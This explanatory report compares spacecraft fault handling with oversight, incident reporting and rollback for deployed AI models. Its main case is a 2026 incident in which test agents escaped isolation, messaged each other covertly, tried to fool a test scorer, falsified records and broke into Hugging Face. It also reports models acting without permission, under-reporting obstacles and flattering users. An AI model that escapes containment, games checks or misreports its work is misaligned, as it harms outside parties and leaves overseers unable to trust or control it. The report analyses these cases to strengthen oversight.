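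Half an hour later, the loop was still too cold. The controllers had commanded a valve to bypass the cooling completely, but it had jammed. A team that treated the shutdown as an ordinary pump failure and kept restarting the pump could have let dangerously cold fluid freeze a heat exchanger and cause an ammonia leak, which would have been far worse than the loss of cooling.

The controllers therefore protected the equipment before diagnosing the loop. Engineers in the evaluation room reviewed the valve's history and manufacturing records, and ground controllers spent several days trying workarounds by remote command. Astronauts eventually had to go outside and replace the pump module. Trying the commands first was reasonable, since replacing the module on a spacewalk puts people at risk and uses up a spare.

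But the delay was risky, because until the repair, one failure in Cooling Loop B would have left the station with no cooling. The nuclear method measures that danger better than lost income does. If Loop B had one chance in 1,000 of failing on any given day (an invented figure), ten days without Loop A would have carried about a 1 per cent chance of losing all cooling. Managers could have compared that with the risk of an earlier spacewalk.

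Voyager 1's team had no working backup to switch to when the spacecraft stopped sending readable data on 14 November 2023. The spacecraft still received commands and otherwise seemed to be working. The problem involved the flight data system, the computer that packages measurements for transmission to Earth. The trade publication EEJournal reports that the memory of that computer's backup had failed in October 1981.

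The team first had to find out which part had failed. A month after the failure, engineers knew only that the computer wasn't communicating properly with the unit that prepares its data for the radio (NASA, *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer*, 2023). In early March 2024 they sent a command that made the computer transmit its whole memory. According to NASA (2024), this showed that about 3 per cent of the memory was corrupted, probably because a single chip had failed. The computer holds only 8,192 words of 16 bits each, so about 256 words were damaged, including some of the program.

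Nobody could repair the chip, and no single space elsewhere in the memory could hold the lost code. The engineers divided the code into sections, stored these in different places, and corrected every reference to the old locations. They began with the code that handles data on the spacecraft's health, and sent it on 18 April 2024. A signal takes about 22½ hours each way, so they had to wait until 20 April to learn that the fix had worked. They planned to move the code for the scientific data over the following weeks.

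Five months without data was a serious loss for science, but the spacecraft was in no apparent danger, so the team had time to be patient. A hurried command could have permanently disabled the only working flight data computer. NASA couldn't determine whether a particle from space had hit the chip or the chip had worn out after 46 years. The engineers could make the repair without knowing the cause because they knew which part of the memory to avoid.

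## Who watches deployed AI, and how its incidents are reported

AI companies operate many of the models they build, so the same company often employs the people who run a model, investigate its behaviour, approve its release and check how those three jobs are done. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published rules for dividing this work. The rules cover releasing a new model in much more detail than monitoring one already in use.

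### The four jobs inside the companies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, judges what a new model can do and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who also appoint the group's members. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Under the April 2025 edition of the company's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

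The 2025 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly left the decision to the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer, who then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. In both companies, the person who runs the business also accepts the risk, much as Integral's operations manager led the team and approved its changes.

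When a researcher starts a test or a training run, which may launch thousands of agents, software searches their activity for signs of trouble. No one sits at a console watching a single model. At OpenAI, cybersecurity tools alert on-call staff to suspicious behaviour on the network, while other programs read the reasoning that models write out. Until the summer of 2026, the monitoring of written reasoning concentrated on models that OpenAI's staff used for programming and largely left out research and testing, where the trouble started.

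OpenAI's technical report does not identify whom the on-call staff answered to, or who approved restarting a set of tests on 7 July, four days before the agents in those tests began breaking into another company. OpenAI has promised a protocol that will specify who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify the people affected and approve a return to normal. Satellite operators usually decide these matters before launch.

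| Job | At OpenAI in July 2026 | Changes announced since |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Research staff who start tests and training runs | Tighter limits on what the agents can reach |
| Diagnosing | On-call security staff | Software that can page security, safety and research staff at any hour |
| Approving | Company leaders for releases, nobody named for restarting a test | A protocol that will name who approves restarts |
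| Checking | The advisory group and the board committee | Outside assessors, from November |

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The company had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test, and ran the models as agents on machines that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out anyway. Between 11 and 13 July, without any person telling them to, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that other people share.

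OpenAI had several chances to notice beforehand. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software store as a message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that its agents were exchanging messages through the store. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

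On 4 July, the agents' activity overwhelmed the store and it went down. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the store offline, removed the credentials the agents had used and told the store's developer about the flaw. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although one team had seen it in May and on-call staff had identified it eight days before the incident. Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators had no open anomaly report to keep a known discrepancy in view, and OpenAI doesn't say whether anybody opened one for the message board in May or June. If somebody had, and the report had stayed open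 until a reviewer accepted an explanation, the people deciding whether to restart the tests would have had a good chance of finding it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says, more mildly, that some early signals could in hindsight have triggered an earlier response. The signals were less clear at the time, since a test of hacking skills is bound to set off security alerts. That is a reason to have a rule for such alerts, because the person on call will always have an innocent explanation for them.

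Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself. It cut off the intruder's access on 13 July, according to Dubach, who writes about technology on a personal website. On 16 July it published a notice saying an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. By then it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model was behind them (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

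The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, another alert at OpenAI pointed to a different problem: agents were attacking the company's own research systems. While investigating, responders found credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. The two companies had been investigating different parts of the same event. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

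| Interval | Time |
|---|---|
| First security alert to the start of the break-in (27 June to 11 July) | 14 days |
| Start of the break-in to the alert that led OpenAI to it (11 to 19 July) | 8 days |
| That alert to telling Hugging Face (19 to 20 July) | 1 day |
| Telling Hugging Face to telling the public (20 to 21 July) | 1 day |

OpenAI reported quickly once it understood what had happened. It lost time earlier, in the periods covered by the first two rows, when its staff had parts of the answer but no procedure for combining them.

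Stopping the models took longer than finding them. Responders began shutting down the tests soon after the alert, and by 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving that family of research models. On 29 July it found and stopped one more version. To switch everything off, an operator needs an accurate list of what is running, which configuration control is meant to provide.

### A new default

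OpenAI has since connected its monitoring of models' reasoning to a paging system meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

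This reverses the burden of proof that applied on 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test. The Columbia board wanted the same reversal at NASA. The new rule should also be easier to follow at night, since the person on call only has to recognise that they are unsure. It will waste some computing time on false alarms, and if these are frequent, staff may become too quick to dismiss alerts as false.

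OpenAI says that if the new monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI studied this incident and then improved the monitor's ability to spot the kinds of behaviour involved. An outside test using behaviour that the monitor's designers had not seen would be much better evidence.

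### What the company and METR each reported

On 26 August, the company and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each published a report. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents did and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

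The OpenAI and METR accounts mostly agree but differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR concluded that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and less to steal answers. OpenAI also describes agents reasoning about the scorer, so the difference is largely one of emphasis. But it affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that already has an answer and is trying to make it look honestly earned.

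The difficulty of the tasks helps explain why so many agents looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Some of the 198 probably had no solution.

The larger difference is in what each organisation was free to examine. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions before the work began: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question, which was fair, but its answer was the most likely to shift some blame from the models to the test.

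The agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies, so METR did not assess why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June or who decided to restart testing on 7 July. The public has only OpenAI's account of those points. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings, but their role was to assist its lawyers.

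METR began with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR questioned how complete these were, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied nearly 1,200 more, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR revised its findings substantially both times. If METR had published after the planned two days, its report would have relied on a sample picked by OpenAI, the company it was investigating.

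The full set was too large for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the attack, do much of the analysis. METR found errors in the model's work, noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was describing, and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7 per cent of the records contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, though only in small and obvious experiments.

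OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the basic terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where METR says so. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that it considered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An air accident investigator doesn't have to weigh this, because the airline can't refuse an investigation.

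In July, METR had described what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, its list includes running the models involved, seeing complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, METR spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received most of the relevant records, but could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. Its seven questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

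Early accounts of an incident are often wrong, and both companies revised theirs. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections are not a failure as long as they are dated and open. US nuclear plants can also retract an early report.

### Two slower discoveries

An AI incident involving Australia's Medicare portal happened in June 2026, was discovered in August and was reported to the Australian government in September. Discovery took between one and three months, and reporting then took between a day and two months. The first delay was a monitoring problem, and stricter reporting deadlines would not have shortened it. Deadlines can prevent the second kind of delay, because somebody already knows about the incident and only has to report it.

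On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had committed breaches as far back as April. Either nobody recognised the breaches at the time, or somebody did and the company didn't publish them until July. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's case prompted a search of old records.

Childers asks satellite operators to do a similar search after a fault. An AI company can do this more easily because it can keep a record of everything its agents did and search it again once it knows better what to look for. OpenAI searched its training records this way after the attack and found a trend that had been in them for weeks, in which agents shared data without permission more and more often as training went on.

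In all three cases, the public depended on a company to publish, although Hugging Face's notice would have made silence awkward for OpenAI.

### What the law makes a company report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law to require reports of incidents from the developers of the most advanced models. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

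- somebody gains access to a model's internal values, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

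A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

The attack on Hugging Face, the best-documented AI incident so far, may not qualify. Nobody has reported an injury or damage on that scale, which rules out the first three kinds. The fourth is arguable. Agents did falsify some of their records, but the company would have to decide whether this materially raised a catastrophic risk, and whether a hacking test counts as one designed to bring out deception.

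New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of an incident is close to California's, but its reporting deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. A signatory sends a first report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A cyberattack by a company's agents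 fits the five-day category much better than anything in California's list.

It is less clear whether the code covers a model that never leaves the company. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) notes that the EU's threshold, like others he examined, depends on the computing used in training and takes no account of how a model is used afterwards. Lawyers have argued that the Act covers internal use with narrow exceptions, but according to Ansari nobody has worked out what that means in practice. The research model that did most of the damage was not on the market, although GPT-5.6 Sol was.

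In its account of its response, OpenAI covers the affected companies, its advisers and the public, but doesn't mention a report to a regulator. It may have made one without saying so.

The table applies several deadlines to OpenAI's dates, supposing for the sake of comparison that each rule had covered the event.

| Deadline | Counting from the 27 June alert | Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI found the link |
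|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (US nuclear plants, impaired safety system) | 27 or 28 June | 20 or 21 July |
| 72 hours (New York, and individuals in European aviation) | 30 June | 23 July |
| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | 2 July | 25 July |
| 15 days (California) | 12 July | 4 August |

The left-hand column shows what a report could have prevented. All its deadlines except California's would have expired at least nine days before the attack began, and California's would have fallen on the attack's second day. The right-hand column matters little because OpenAI had disclosed the incident publicly by 21 July, before nearly every deadline in that column.

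But no AI law clearly required a report on 27 June, since nobody had yet come to harm. Nuclear plants have to report an impaired safety system even if they never needed it, and European aviation rules also cover events that hurt nobody. The AI rules mostly require reports only after harm, except for California's fourth category, which has many conditions. By that standard, the agents' bypassing of the barrier meant to contain them was an internal matter until they reached somebody else's computers.

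A regulator could do little with a report on every near miss, because a company that runs tens of thousands of agents may see hundreds of attempts to get around a restriction in a day. Nuclear rules avoid this problem by naming the barriers that reports must cover. An AI rule could similarly require a report whenever an agent gets past a boundary that the company relies on to isolate it, and leave failed attempts for periodic summaries. Such a rule would have covered the unauthorised internet access in late May.

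Reporting deadlines also depend on when the company learns of the incident. The EU code counts from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and California counts from discovery. OpenAI did not know of its involvement until a week after the attack had ended. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time than one that watches closely, and a company that never looks may never have to report. A nuclear plant is less likely to miss an incident because of its instruments. AI reporting duties would work much better if companies also had a duty to monitor.

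A faster report helps only if the agency receiving it can ask good questions. Even the NRC, which had its own engineers, let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running, and few state emergency offices employ anyone who could judge whether a hacking test needs to stop.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to let employees raise safety concerns anonymously and to update them on the response. But this channel covers only catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law. An engineer who sees something merely strange, as somebody at OpenAI did in May, has no equivalent of the confidential system that lets US pilots report their own mistakes.

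### Evaluators inside the building

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has invited independent groups to test early versions of its models before release. Such tests could not have caught the problem in July because the model mainly responsible was never going to be released. METR tried a broader approach in early 2026, when several companies let it examine their best internal models and how the companies monitored them. METR could disclose only the non-public details that the companies approved (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

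In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its pledge risks only embarrassment.

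Anthropic announced in October that METR had started work. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

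Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of its kind so far, and will set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research is placing six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that access limited to each evaluation's needs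 falls short of what Altman had promised. He is right on the published terms, because these are defined projects, whereas an employee can pursue a concern beyond the project where it arose.

Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The restriction is particularly important because interviews can provide evidence that documents don't. NASA's Starliner investigators learned much of what they knew about pressure on dissenters from interviews, and few documents would have backed it up. A report on who knew what at OpenAI in June would depend on the same kind of evidence.

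None of the published terms gives an outside evaluator the power to stop a test, a training run or a release. METR is fairly independent financially because it takes no payment for this work. It makes its own technical judgements, but the company decides which records exist and which ones METR can't see. METR's only real power is to publish, which is also largely true of the panels that advise NASA. Its reports can be quite useful if they come out while the company can still change its plans, but they are of very little use if they come out months later.

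The companies also choose who checks them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes to limit this with standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a body to audit the auditors. Many of its contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as experience of auditing.

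Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can vouch mainly for a particular system. At the fourth, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. They placed the best practice as of January 2026 at the first level, recommended the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and judged the top two not yet feasible. METR's access at Anthropic looks like a step towards the second level, which requires more non-public information and a view of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to expire when the facts behind it change, which may happen within days for an AI model.

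Illinois will make audits mandatory from 2028, which matters most for the companies least inclined to invite an auditor. A mandatory audit can still be weak if the company picks the auditor, pays for the audit and sets the questions. The July investigation was valuable largely because METR could go back for better data, but METR missed the decisions of 27 June and 7 July because they were outside the questions it had agreed to answer.

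## Testing, rolling back and diagnosing deployed AI models

An audit of an AI model can go out of date overnight, because a company can change how the model behaves without retraining it. Behaviour depends not only on the weights (the numerical values set in training) but also on the system prompt (standing instructions the company places before each conversation), the tools the model may use, and the serving software that runs the model and delivers its answers.

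### Five kinds of change

The last column reflects what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published about the cases in this section.

| Change | Example | Usual review |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | An update trained on users' ratings | A release review, fullest for the most capable models |
| System prompt | A line telling the model to be brief | Some tests and internal use, sometimes less |
| Tool permission | Letting an agent reach the internet | Rarely described |
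| Monitoring threshold | The score at which a monitor alerts staff | Rarely described |
| Serving software | A new way of sharing requests among servers | Standard tests, spot checks and a trial on a small group |

Changing a monitoring threshold deserves a review similar to the one for the motor-current limit on the invented satellite. Both changes alter a single number, and this one leaves the model itself unchanged, but it can affect which actions staff are alerted to. Suppose a monitor scores how suspicious each of an agent's actions is, from 0 to 1, and staff raise the alert threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 because of false alarms. An action that scores 0.85 would no longer trigger an alert.

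Companies have begun to review new weights earlier. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, a model in that class must pass an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as intended, before OpenAI's own staff use it. The other four kinds of change get less attention, although some of them have caused problems that customers noticed before the company did.

### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

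On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released new weights for GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through OpenAI's review.

Automated tests had covered personality and skills such as mathematics and programming. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users. Specialists in model behaviour had also talked to the model. A small number of customers had then tried it in an A/B test, which gives two groups different versions and compares their reactions.

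Some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no pre-launch test for it. The company therefore had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good scores and customers who liked the model. It launched the model and later called that the wrong decision.

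The customers' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because people often like being agreed with. The same bias affected the model's reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those scores, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test judged the result by the same kind of rating, so a larger test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

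By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement. The last promise matters most because the next problem may also be one that nobody has written a test for.

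### Grok's prompt

At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, was unauthorised and broke the company's policies.

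xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to set up a team that would watch around the clock for incidents its automated systems missed. But it already had a review process, and whoever made the change got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. A second rule would not help much if the same person could still edit the live prompt. The software needs to reject any prompt that lacks a reviewer's approval.

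Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for odd instructions, provided Grok is running the published text. xAI could check this automatically by comparing the live prompt with the approved one every few minutes, as a satellite team reads back memory it has just changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Two such incidents in about three months suggest that xAI did not secure the prompt after the first.

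### Three faults at once

In August 2025, some users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The company eventually found three faults in its serving software, which it describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

The first fault began on 5 August and sent 0.8 per cent of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people were affected repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual. The second fault made models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in a program that prepares code for Google's AI chips, sometimes excluded the most probable next word.

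Anthropic had run standard tests and spot checks and had tried changes on small groups first. The tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. They were also too noisy. If a request sent to the wrong server were 10 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer (an invented figure), the average score would fall by 0.08 points with 0.8 per cent of requests affected, and by 1.6 points in the worst hour. On a test of 1,000 questions where the model normally gets 80 per cent right, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. Anthropic would have needed about a million questions to reduce that variation to half the 0.08-point drop.

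A better test would look for the specific fault, such as an unexpected Thai character, instead of measuring average quality. Anthropic has added a test for that fault. It also promised to run its quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use, since tests run elsewhere can't detect misrouted requests.

The three faults also made one another harder to diagnose because each produced different symptoms at different rates on different equipment. Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected that day's load-balancing change because it was routine.

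Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which involved new weights:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Users preferred better answers, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude kept forgetting why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
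- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt limiting the length of replies. It removed the instruction four days later.

The prompt change had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a problem only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a wider set of tests. On one of these tests, the instruction lowered scores by 3 per cent. Anthropic now runs broad tests on every change to the Claude Code system prompt. It has also promised a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable.

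### What OpenAI required before it resumed training

OpenAI's 2026 pauses affected training and internal use more than products on sale. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research systems if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold longer. Smaller training runs and work on products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

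The conditions in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) included:

- stronger isolation for software that runs code written by a model
- network controls designed so that breaking into one component would not be enough to reach the internet
- monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol
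- stronger evidence, throughout training, that the model was behaving as intended.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports how the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, did on a test built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after studying that incident, so the result is weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen yet.

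Twenty-three days after the restart, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. The August conditions had either not been applied to that part of the system or not worked there.

During the second pause, OpenAI ran a more demanding test in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired what they found and resumed training on 1 October. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that others could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

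OpenAI resumed training without internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The natural way to check would be to have people or agents from outside the company attempt a break-out.

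One flaw that OpenAI's agents found was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had corrected the source code in February, before anyone knew that the error was a security risk, but they had not released a new version, so OpenAI was still exposed.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less truthful about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation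 and reporting back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

These faults may share a cause, though this is only a plausible guess: training that rewards an agent for pushing past obstacles can also teach it to push past restrictions, since both stand between the agent and a finished task. OpenAI planned to look for the root cause, keep the same base model and apply more reinforcement learning that rewarded the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

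Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)). Before OpenAI let more of its staff use the model for programming, it assessed the model's behaviour, better isolated its research systems and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them.

GPT-6.2 still has trouble reporting its work accurately. OpenAI's safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found it similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about. OpenAI was still investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI therefore released a model with a known weakness in one of the areas that had stopped the previous launch, before it knew the cause. The comparison with GPT-6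 Astra doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 improved on the cancelled model.

### Anthropic's delay

In August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 30 November, it had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

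Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay in training a new AI model. The company was moving engineers to safety and monitoring, and had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. It would extend the delay if it had not made satisfactory progress on safety and security by January (UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026)). Smaller research runs continued (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026)).

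A delay is easier to use well before anything goes wrong than during an emergency. But "satisfactory progress" is a loose condition for resuming, because the people who want to train the model also decide whether progress is satisfactory. Anthropic could make the condition firmer by publishing a short list of tests now and asking METR, which already has staff inside the company, to report in January whether Anthropic has passed them.

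Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. The main purpose is to slow a cycle in which models improve their successors, but the wait also gives faults time to appear. GPT-4o's sycophancy became obvious within three days of release, while Anthropic took 30 days to deploy a fix for its first routing fault in 2025. UNN reports that Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

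### Roll back first, then keep looking

Switching to a backup is much less risky for an AI company than for a satellite operator with one spare, because the company can copy the files that make up the previous version of a model. Leaving a bad update in place for an extra day also exposes a great many people to it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Restoring the old version first is therefore nearly always right, as long as the company has kept that version in working order and the old version doesn't have a worse fault.

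Anthropic could not reproduce the third fault of 2025 on Sonnet 4, but it withdrew the change from that model anyway. Waiting for proof would have exposed customers to a possible fault to save a little computing time.

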